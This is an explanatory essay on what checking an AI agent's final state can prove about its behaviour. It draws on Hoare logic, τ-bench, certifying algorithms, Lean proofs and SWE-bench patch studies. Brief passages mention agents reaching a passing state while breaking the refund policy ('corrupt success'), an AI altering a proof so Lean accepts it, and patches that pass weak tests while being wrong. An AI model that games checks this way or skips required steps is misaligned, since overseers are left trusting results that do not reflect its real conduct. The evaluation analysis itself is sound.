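# What checking an agent's outcomes can and cannot certify about its behavior

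## End states, runs and contracts

An outcome check tests only what an AI agent leaves behind when it finishes a task. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop with tools, which are functions for reading and changing a customer database, a file system or a web shop. After the agent finishes, a short program checks the database or the files and returns pass or fail.

A good reason to test agents by their outcomes is that an agent's own account of its work is weak evidence. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that ends its run by saying "Your flight has been booked". The guide defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database. Checking the database also leaves the agent free to take any route, so the developers don't need to foresee every good one.

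A pass, though, only describes the state of a database. People who rely on it usually want to know about the agent, such as whether it followed the company's rules or will treat tomorrow's customer as well as today's. Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem for programs since the 1940s, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### States, traces and systems

A *state* is the value of everything in the environment at one moment. In an online shop, that includes every row of the order, refund and address tables. A *trace* is the record of one run from beginning to end. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), a paper on the formal theory of security policies, defines a trace as a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, .... *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, instead builds traces from events, such as a traffic light turning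 green or a pedestrian pressing a button. A state can include a field naming the action that produced it, so the choice between states and events matters less than it seems. For agents, a useful trace includes tool calls, messages and the states in between.

A *system* is the set of all the traces it can produce. (Clarkson and Schneider make every trace infinite for mathematical convenience; when a run stops, they repeat its last state forever.) For an agent this set is very large, and one run shows one member of it. A language model's output varies between attempts, so the same request on the same database can lead to different runs. Anthropic recommends several trials of each task for that reason.

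A rule about behavior is also a set of traces, called a *trace property*, which contains every trace the rule allows. A system satisfies the property when every trace it can produce is in that set. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not write to the network after it has read from a file. No single state can break this rule, because reading and writing are each allowed and only doing them in that order violates it.

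A *specification* is the written statement of a rule, which Bartocci and colleagues distinguish from the property it describes. Several specifications can describe the same property, and a specification in imprecise English may not make clear which property its writer meant.

### Hoare triples and contracts

Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, a lecture at the Collège de France, traces the logic of programs to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969. Hoare's paper, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation P {Q} R, with the program inside the braces. Later authors moved the braces to the conditions and changed the letters, which gives the now usual form {P} C {Q}, called the *Hoare triple*. It means that whenever the program C starts in a state where the *precondition* P is true, and C finishes, the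 *postcondition* Q is true in the final state.

The triple covers every run from every permitted starting state, but it describes only the state at the start and end of each run.

Hoare's worked example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to zero, then, while y is no greater than r, subtracts y from r and adds one to q. The postcondition is that r is smaller than y and that x = r + y × q. The precondition is "true", so x and y can be any non-negative whole numbers. Hoare proves the triple in twelve lines and notes that the triple expresses a necessary but not a sufficient condition for the program's correctness.

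If y is zero, each subtraction changes nothing and the program runs forever. The triple still holds, because it covers only runs that finish. A program that ignored its input and set x, q and r to 0 and y to 1 would also meet the postcondition without dividing anything, since 0 = 0 + 1 × 0 and 0 is smaller than 1.

Hoare's reading of the triple is called *partial correctness*. Under this reading, a program that never stops counts as correct, which is why the division program passes even when y = 0. *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1974) extended the method to *total correctness*, which also requires the program to terminate. The division program is totally correct once the precondition includes y > 0. Termination is a liveness property, a requirement that something eventually happens.

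Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, made preconditions and postconditions an everyday programming tool. His paper *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) treats each call from one piece of software to another as a contract between a client and a supplier. In his example, a client gives a Paris courier a package of at most five kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. If the package is heavier, the courier owes the client nothing. In software, the client is the calling program and the supplier is the routine it calls. The caller must meet the precondition and the routine must then meet the postcondition, so a violation of either shows which of the two has the bug.

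Meyer's postconditions can also refer to the state at the start of the call. Writing "old" before a variable gives its value on entry, so the postcondition of a routine that adds a child to a tree node can require that the number of children equal the old number plus one. Such a condition compares two states, whereas Hoare's division formula describes only one.

An agent is party to two contracts at once. It is the supplier to the person who made the request and the client of each tool it calls. As a client, it must meet the tool's precondition. If a shop permits refunds only on eligible orders, for example, the agent is responsible for ensuring that an order is eligible before it calls the refund tool. Meyer insists that guaranteeing the precondition, which the client must do, is different from testing for it before every call. Whether the agent must look up each order, or whether it is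 enough that the order is in fact eligible, depends on how the shop has written the rule.

A proof in Hoare's style needs the text of the program, and nobody can work out from a language model's billions of parameters what it will do with a refund request. *Runtime verification* instead checks runs as they happen. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define it as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. A *monitor* does the checking by reading a finite trace and returning a verdict. They contrast this with model checking, an older method that examines every possible execution of a model of the system. A monitor needs no such model, so it can work on a black box. Bartocci and colleagues note that runtime verification gives precise information about the run at hand but limited coverage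 of all the others.

### Outcome checks and how τ-bench uses them

In these terms, an *outcome check* is a function c that takes only the last state of a run, sₙ, and returns pass or fail. Two runs that end in the same state therefore always get the same verdict. The check is a postcondition evaluated on a single run, but a fairly restricted one, because without a copy of the first state it can't use Meyer's "old" values.

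How much the definition excludes depends on what counts as the state. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines a global state with two parts: a world state, made up of the databases, and a history that logs every action, observation and message. A predicate on both parts would cover the whole run, so "final state" has to mean the final world state alone if checking outcomes is to differ from checking traces. Even then the distinction is not perfectly sharp, because many real databases keep timestamps or audit logs, and a check that reads those recovers part of the trace.

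τ²-Bench is the second version of τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents from the company Sierra, which builds such agents commercially. In the original, from 2024, the agent works for a shop or an airline. It has a written policy to follow and tools that read and change the company's database, while a second language model plays the customer. To score a run, the evaluators compare the database at the end with an expected database, the one that the correct actions would have produced from the same starting point. They also look through the agent's messages for any information that the customer was supposed to receive.

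Comparing whole databases works only if the task has one right answer, so the task writers word the simulated customer's instructions to lead to a single solution. They can still miss other solutions. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-Bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the expected one.

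The second version adds a telephone company whose customers have to do part of the work themselves, such as switching off airplane mode on a simulated phone. It also increases the number of scoring criteria to five, and each task can use a selection of them.

| Criterion in τ²-Bench | What the scorer examines | Final world state only? |
|---|---|---|
| Database check | The final database, against the expected one | Yes |
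| Status assertions | Named conditions, such as whether the phone service is connected | Yes |
| Communicated information | What the agent told the customer | No |
| Natural-language assertions | The history, against a sentence such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue" | No |
| Action matching | Whether each step of the reference solution occurs in the run | No |

By the definition above, only the database check and the status assertions are outcome checks. The telephone tasks use only status assertions. Barres and colleagues generate these tasks from small parts, each of which has a function that creates a fault (such as turning on airplane mode), a function that repairs it, and an assertion about the final state. A program combines the parts into 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. For every combination, the program confirms that the assertions hold once all the repairs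 are made and that the problem persists until the last repair. This is a decent guarantee that each task is solvable and that the starting state does not already pass.

Different implementations of the same benchmark can define success slightly differently. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a re-implementation in a public collection of AI tests, describes a telephone task as successful when the end state matches *and* the agent has made all the required tool calls correctly, which is more than the original requires. According to its documentation, the public leaderboard cuts runs off at 100 messages. A cap like this ensures that every run ends and so has a final state to inspect.

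The current version, which Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announced in March 2026, adds banking tasks in which the agent must find the bank's rules in a collection of 698 documents. Sierra scores these tasks by whether the agent updated the bank's database correctly, not by how polished the conversation sounds. According to Inspect Evals, the expected database for most of these tasks comes from replaying the required actions, so an error in the list of actions leads to an error in the verdict. In the same release, Sierra also corrected wrong expected actions in the older tasks.

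### Seven runs of one refund

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks an agent to refund $40 on order 17. The shop's policy requires the agent to first look up whether the order is eligible, refund it only if it is, and send the money to the card used for the purchase. The outcome check makes two status assertions about the final database: order 17 has the status "refunded", and a refund entry for $40 exists. It does not compare the rest of the database.

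Order 17 really is eligible. Here are seven runs, all of which pass.

- Run A: the agent looks up order 17, sees that it is eligible, and refunds $40 to the right card.
- Run B: the agent does the same, except that it credits the wrong card.
- Run C: the agent makes the refund properly and also deletes another customer's address.
- Run D: the agent does nothing at all. A scheduled job in the shop's own software happens to issue the refund in the meantime.
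- Run E: the agent mixes up the digits and reads the eligibility of order 71. That order is eligible too, so the agent goes ahead and refunds order 17.
- Run F: the agent pays the refund first and looks up the eligibility afterwards.
- Run G: the agent takes every step of run A in the right order, but it would have paid whatever the lookup returned, because the customer had threatened to complain.

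If the database keeps no record of who created an entry or when, runs D, E, F and G leave exactly the same database as run A. Runs B and C leave databases that differ from it only in fields the check does not read.

A careful team would test more than this. In an example refund task in Anthropic's guide, the final state must show a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and the trace must show that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. But the bare check makes it easier to see which added requirement would catch which run.

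The wrong card in run B raises the question of whether the person who wrote the check listed everything that makes a refund correct. The deleted address in run C raises the questions of what else the agent changed and how anyone could have listed in advance everything it should leave alone. In run D, the question is whether the agent caused the refund it gets credit for. In run E, it is whether the agent's method would have worked on a day when orders 17 and 71 differed. In run F, it is whether the agent followed the prescribed order of steps. Run F is a small case of what researchers call corrupt success, in which a run reaches the required end state but breaks a rule about how to get there. In run G, the steps are all in order, but it is unclear what the agent would have done if the lookup had come back negative. A more basic question, which comes before all of these, is what a pass proves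 if all seven runs earn one.

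## What a correct end state proves

A pass proves that the postcondition was true when the run ended. In the refund example, the postcondition covers only one order's status and one refund entry, so we learn little about the agent from a pass. But for some tasks only the end state matters, and then a pass can be better evidence than watching the agent work, however closely.

### Answers that come with a witness

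*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs designed to make their answers easy to check. A *certifying algorithm* returns each answer with a *witness*, which is evidence that the answer is right. A separate program, the *checker*, reads the input, answer and witness, then accepts or rejects. The designer proves once that whenever the checker accepts, the answer meets the postcondition for that input, unless the input broke the precondition. After that, users need to trust only the checker.

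A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. It can be two-coloured if every point can be coloured red or blue so that each line joins a red point to a blue one. For example, four points a, b, c and d can form a square, with lines a–b, b–c, c–d and d–a. This graph can be two-coloured, and the witness is a colouring with a and c red and b and d blue. The checker confirms that the two ends of each of the four lines have different colours.

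Adding the diagonal a–c changes the answer to no. The witness is a loop with an odd number of lines, here a–b–c–a. If a is red, b must be blue and c must be red, but a line joins c to a. The checker confirms that the three lines exist, form a loop and are odd in number.

To find this loop, the program colours a red and its neighbours b, c and d blue, and records which point gave each its colour. It then checks every line for ends of the same colour. Both ends of b–c are blue, so the program traces b and c back to a, and the two paths plus b–c make the loop. This works for any connected graph, because two points of the same colour are either both an even or both an odd number of steps from the start. The two paths therefore have an even total length, and adding the line between the points makes it odd.

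The user doesn't have to follow any of that. Only the programmer needs the theorem that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd loop, which guarantees that there is always a witness to return.

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher came to this approach through a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) recounts that in 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that LEDA had declared impossible to draw without crossing lines, along with a drawing of it that had none. Mehlhorn and Näher took some days to find the mistake, and concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way its users can easily check. The checkers are usually short. LEDA's program for matching, which pairs off as many points of a graph as possible, has 280 lines, and its checker has 26.

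McConnell and colleagues note that if someone tampers with the program and the checker still accepts its output, the user has a correct answer and no reason to care about the tampering. The same would be true of a two-colouring from a careless or hostile AI agent. But the guarantee covers only that graph, and the program may fail on the next one.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematical proof has the same structure. The statement is the input, "this is a theorem" is the answer, and the proof is the witness. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a *formal proof* as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers generally do the checking, because there are too many steps for people. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its *kernel* is the small program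 that checks them.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed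 that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption hidden in its 175,187 files.

None of these people had to understand the argument. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines with identical theorem statements. It also passed Rubinstein's checks. The original proof is more than two hundred times as long, but both establish the theorem equally well.

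A proof in ordinary prose is harder to judge. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo on the day of Alpöge's release. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Readers have to assess the author's reasoning in a draft like this because it has no separate witness that a program could check.

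Lean also doesn't check any prose that accompanies the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, warn that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument to get Lean to accept it. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof still proves its own theorem, but it gives readers no assurance about the written argument.

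The checker has to be right too. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's kernel accepted in July 2026 because of a bug. An outdated version of an independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel and in October added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) points out that a bug in the compiler used to build con-leche could still make it go wrong. A translation of con-leche into a second programming language guards against that. Breitner had only just created con-leche when the Riemann proof appeared and the community used the checker on it (*Riemann con leche*, Breitner, 2026).

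### When a pass is enough

The two-colouring and the Lean proof have several features that the refund check lacks. First, the postcondition is complete, so an answer that meets it has nothing else wrong with it. It is easy to write a postcondition that is incomplete. McConnell and colleagues note that checking whether a sorting program's output is in order isn't enough, because the output must also contain the same items as the input. Otherwise an empty list would pass. The refund check has a similar gap because it leaves out the card. Proof checkers also depend on the formal statement they are given, and they don't check whether it matches what people meant.

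The checker must also read everything the postcondition depends on. For sorting, that includes the original list, and a program that can alter its input could replace that list with one that is easier to sort. One remedy, from McConnell and colleagues, is for the checker to keep a private copy. An outcome check reads only the final state, so the original must either remain there, where the agent can't change it, or be built into the check from the start, as it is in τ-bench's expected databases. Even a short checker can omit a necessary test. Alkassar and colleagues report that a published version of LEDA's matching checker never tested whether the pairs overlapped.

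A two-colouring program only returns an answer, so there is nothing else to inspect. Agents send emails, move money and run code, and the check may not cover these effects. Even a Lean file can have such effects, because compiling it can run code. In the blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes testing 13 million lines that Anthropic had generated for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put them in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all the user's files. A file that deleted them could still contain a valid proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, the community ran the proof checkers on an inert export, which malicious code in the source could not reach.

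Finally, the claim has to be about the product, not its maker. Lean's acceptance of the proof shows that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not that Claude reasons reliably or how much Alpöge contributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Alpöge's contribution. In the refund example, runs D to G all pass, which supports the claim that order 17 has the status "refunded" but not the claim that the agent handles refunds properly.

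### What passes say about the next run

Users of a certifying program don't have to predict whether its next answer will be correct, because the checker runs on every new answer. Many agent tests can't be run this way once the agent is in use. A test that compares the final database with the expected one requires someone to determine the expected one beforehand, and nobody has done that for future customers' requests. Developers therefore have to extrapolate from the test runs.

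Suppose an agent passes all of its n test runs, and call its true failure rate p. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the *rule of three*. For 300 runs without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 1% (the exact figure is 0.99%).

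An agent that fails at least 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. So 300 clean runs give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, and a single failure in 300 raises that bound to about 1.6%. Even with 300 clean runs, a shop with 20,000 refunds a month could still have almost 200 failures a month. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean runs.

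Doctors use the same rule for complications they haven't yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read reports of zero complications, provided there were more than 30 patients. Drug regulators require it for adverse reactions that didn't occur in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

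The bound assumes that the runs are independent draws from the tasks the agent will meet in use. Thirty runs on each of ten tasks make 300 runs but cover only ten tasks. If the agent always fails on a type of request that makes up 5% of real traffic, ten randomly chosen tasks will miss that type 60% of the time, and repeating those tasks will then never reveal the problem.

*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, likewise calls for test data that represent the tasks and conditions an agent may encounter. Benchmark designers have reasons to depart from this. For example, τ-bench uses requests with a single solution, though real customers are often vaguer. And when a customer keeps rewording a request until the agent pays, those requests are not a random sample.

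The agent must stay the same as well. If it gets a new model version, changed instructions or a new tool, the old runs no longer count towards the 300. It must also behave in use as it did in testing.

Even when all this holds, the rule only limits how often the agent will fail the check. Run B passes the check, so an agent could pass 300 times while sending every refund to the wrong card.

### One success in k tries, or k successes in k tries

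Testers use two measures for an agent that sometimes fails, and their results can differ greatly. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. *pass^k*, which comes from the original τ-bench paper, is the probability that all k succeed. Testers average both over the tasks in a benchmark. If an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time, its pass@4 is 99.8% (1 − 0.2⁴) and its pass^4 is 41% (0.8⁴).

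In practice, testers don't know the 80% and have to estimate from a limited number of trials. Say an agent succeeds in six trials out of eight. Of the 70 ways to pick four of the eight, 15 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power would give 32%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, because with only two failures, any four trials include a success.

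*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early τ-bench result in which GPT-4o, released in 2024, succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks but succeeded in all eight attempts on 25% of the tasks. (The paper labels the second figure "pass@8", which usually means success in at least one of eight attempts.) If every task had been equally hard for the model, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The higher figure means that GPT-4o solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

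*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the single-attempt rate to measure consistency separately from skill. Because pass^k is an average, it can also hide changes in performance when an agent gets better at some tasks and worse at others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore adds statistical tests that compare repeated runs of the same task.

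When someone can check a result before using it, as with a mathematical proof or code that has thorough tests, pass@k is a sensible measure because it counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. One correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be enough, however many attempts had failed before it. A shop's customer gets only one run, and the agent may have credited the wrong card by the time anyone notices a failure, so the shop should look at pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed.

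### Judging by results alone

An agent's freedom to take any route matters most on complex tasks. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers not to enforce a rigid sequence of tool calls on such tasks, because the model may take "an unexpected but entirely correct path". In the extreme case of the Riemann proof, a grader who scored Alpöge's 17 million lines by their resemblance to good mathematical writing would have failed them.

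This freedom depends on a postcondition that accepts every good end state. Comparing the result with a single expected database can reject a good one, as Claude Opus 4.5's failed flight-booking task shows. Google suggests having a language model judge whether the agent's chosen steps solved the problem "successfully and safely". The judge has to read the steps to do that, so Google's advice doesn't support checking outcomes alone.

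Checking only results is easiest to justify when a bad method can do no harm except produce a bad result, which the check will catch. A wrong turn in a proof search wastes some computing time, but a mistake in handling a refund can cost a customer money. An agent that skips the eligibility lookup before issuing a refund has also broken the shop's policy, even if the order was eligible and every database row is correct.

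## Incomplete specifications and wrong results that pass

In run B the $40 goes to the wrong card, and the run passes because neither of the check's two assertions covers the card. The shop's policy does, so whoever turned the policy into a check left that requirement out. A requirement can also be missing from the policy itself, because its author didn't write down something everyone in the shop takes for granted, such as that a refund means money and not a voucher.

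A specification is *incomplete* if it accepts at least one result that the people relying on it would call wrong. This problem affects formal specifications with machine-checked proofs as well as simple checks, such as two assertions about an order.

### What a sorting function must do

The *Insertion Sort* chapter of *Software Foundations*, an online textbook on machine-checked proofs, defines a list of numbers as sorted if it is empty, has one element, or has no element greater than the one after it. A check that tests only whether the output is sorted accepts the empty list that McConnell and colleagues warned about. It also accepts the output of a function that returns [7] for every input.

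The chapter therefore defines a correct sorting function f by two conditions, which must hold for every list l:

sorted(f(l)) and permutation(l, f(l))

A permutation has the same elements the same number of times, possibly in a different order. The second condition rules out the empty list and [7], but it isn't enough alone, because a function that returns its input unchanged also satisfies it. The number of times each element appears matters too, because a sorting function that drops duplicates would turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2], which is in order and contains every value in the input.

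For plain numbers, the two conditions permit exactly one output for each input. But if the function sorts a shop's orders by date and two orders have the same date, either may come first. If the accounts department needs those orders to stay in their original sequence, the textbook's definition is incomplete for that department.

An earlier version of the chapter, *Insertion Sort*, tells students that "you can't prove that you have the right specification". It suggests writing a second definition of "sorted", which compares every pair of positions instead of only neighbours, and proving that the two definitions agree. This is a good way to catch a mistake in either definition, but someone who forgot to require that the output be a permutation of the input could complete the proof and still accept a program that always returns the empty list.

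### The oracle problem

A *test oracle* is any procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behavior from its incorrect behavior. Finding one is often harder than finding inputs to test, and software testers call this the *oracle problem*. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, imagine an ideal oracle G, the ground truth, that always gives the right answer. A practical oracle D is *sound* if everything it accepts is right, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right:

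soundness: D(a) ⇒ G(a)

completeness: G(a) ⇒ D(a)

A specification with a missing requirement is incomplete, but the oracle it produces is called *unsound*. The refund check is unsound because it accepts run B. The check for the flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed had the opposite fault, because it rejected a good solution.

Nobody has G except in trivial cases, so testers use substitutes. They may compare the program with a formal specification or an older version, or only watch for crashes, which are wrong in almost any program. When none of these is adequate, a person judges the output, often by expectations that nobody has written down. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as heuristics, which are useful but sometimes lead to the wrong decision.

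### Proofs about the wrong thing

A proof covers every input, which no set of tests can do. But if the formal specification permits a wrong answer, a program that gives that answer can have a valid proof.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A method calculates how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the method correctly returns 462. The researchers replaced the method's body with a line that returns 0, and Dafny verified that version too. The benchmark that supplied the method had labeled its specification "strong".

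Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it permits exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it permits more than one for some input. Of the 3,910 verified methods they examined from two benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. A weak specification isn't always a bad one, because some problems, unlike the ladder problem, have more than one right answer. Swapping red and blue in a correct two-colouring gives another correct two-colouring, so even a perfect postcondition for that problem counts as weak.

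The specification for IronFleet, a distributed system (a program that runs across several computers) verified in Dafny, had the same gap. The code carried out each request exactly once, but the specification didn't require it to. Silva and colleagues recount that other researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, and the verifier still accepted the program. In a payment system, a change like that could charge a customer twice.

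When a language model writes both a program and its specification, a high verification rate may mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method for generating verified code. On HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny checked properties such as termination but not whether the programs computed the right thing. The paper's own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 14.8% did on another. Faulty tests or tools could explain some of those failures, so these figures are not exact rates of bad specifications.

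A proof about a program also doesn't cover the software the program runs on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, with many generated inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the program needs to run.

### Patches that pass their tests

Most evidence on how often wrong results pass comes from coding agents, because other people can examine the code they leave behind. *SWE-bench Verified* is a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. For each task, the agent receives the project's code and an *issue* (a bug report or change request) and writes a *patch*, a set of edits to the code. The patch passes if the project's own tests succeed. Some of these tests failed before the developers' original fix and must now succeed, while others already succeeded and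 must still do so. The developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, not to separate every good patch from every bad one.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied 877 passing patches from three coding tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. The developers' tests already covered the requirements that these patches missed, but SWE-bench hadn't run those tests.

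They then tried *differential testing*, which gives two programs the same inputs and looks for different behavior. A language model read the agent's patch and the developers' fix, then wrote tests meant to pass with one and fail with the other. It found a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches. In one case, the SymPy mathematics library wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with a certain setting switched off. The developers corrected how the library recognized imaginary numbers. The agent made the library skip the check whenever the setting was off, which stopped the false warnings but also the correct ones for coordinates that really are imaginary.

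A difference isn't necessarily an error. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't settle the other 51. They describe issue statements in the benchmark as underspecified, and if an issue doesn't specify what should happen in some situation, inspecting the patch more closely won't reveal it. From this sample, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, counting every undecided patch as acceptable.

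Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) arrive at a higher figure in *SWE-ABS* by writing stronger tests. Their method uses GPT-5 in two stages. The first finds the lines of code that affect the fix or depend on it, and writes tests for any that the existing tests never run. The second writes *mutants*, copies of the developers' fix with a subtle fault added. If a mutant passes all the tests so far, the model writes a new test to catch it. Some mutants turn out to behave correctly, so a vote of three model judgments decides which are faulty. If a correct mutant fails a test, the model loosens that test.

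The researchers applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025, and 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Using the mutants increased the number of tasks in which the new tests caught at least one bad patch from 198 to 251, out of 500. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

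Yu and colleagues reviewed all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 in which the new tests wrongly required some peculiarity of the developers' own fix, and corrected those tests. Leaving out the 53 tasks would reduce the rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. The 11% and 20% figures differ partly because the studies covered different agents and partly because they used different standards of proof. Wang and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if they were certain, while Yu and colleagues counted any patch that failed a strengthened test.

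### What maintainers would accept

Tests can also omit things that matter to a project but are hard to test. In a March 2026 study, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. These four worked on three of the benchmark's projects, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

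The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they would have merged only 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by this 68% baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. The 68% also shows how far even expert human reviewers are from a ground truth.

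The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches ranged from poor style to breaking other code to not fixing the issue, so many of these rejections don't mean that the patch failed to work. Someone who only wants the bug fixed may not mind poor style, but it matters to maintainers because they have to look after the code for years.

METR cautions against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would revise a patch after feedback, and better prompting might remove many of the maintainers' complaints. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally see during a review. The study covered three projects and five models, the newest from late 2025, so it doesn't show how often maintainers would accept a current model's patches. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, but objects to treating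 a score of 60% as though the agent could resolve 60% of real issues.

### Tests that reject good work

A benchmark can be faulty in the other direction too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder set of coding tasks that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

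Tests that let incomplete fixes through were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agent review (about 30 of the 200 broken tasks), and in 9.4% according to the engineers (about 69 of the 249). In the other broken tasks, the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, or the instructions left out a requirement or pointed towards the wrong behavior. These faults mostly fail good solutions and so lower an honest agent's score, which is why the 30% figure can't be read as the share of passes that are false.

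Tests that ask for something unstated or contradictory can still make a pass misleading. The best score on these 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Only 531 of the tasks are not broken, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lax tests can account for about 30 of those. On the rest, the model must have met the unstated or contradictory requirements. It may have inferred the answer from the surrounding code, guessed it, or seen the original fix during training.

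Audits that look mainly for unfair tasks can make a benchmark seem sounder than it is. Epoch AI, a research group, once estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, counting those that were incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to solve. That definition can miss tasks with clear instructions but weak tests, and Yu and colleagues found that wrong patches passed in half of the benchmark's tasks.

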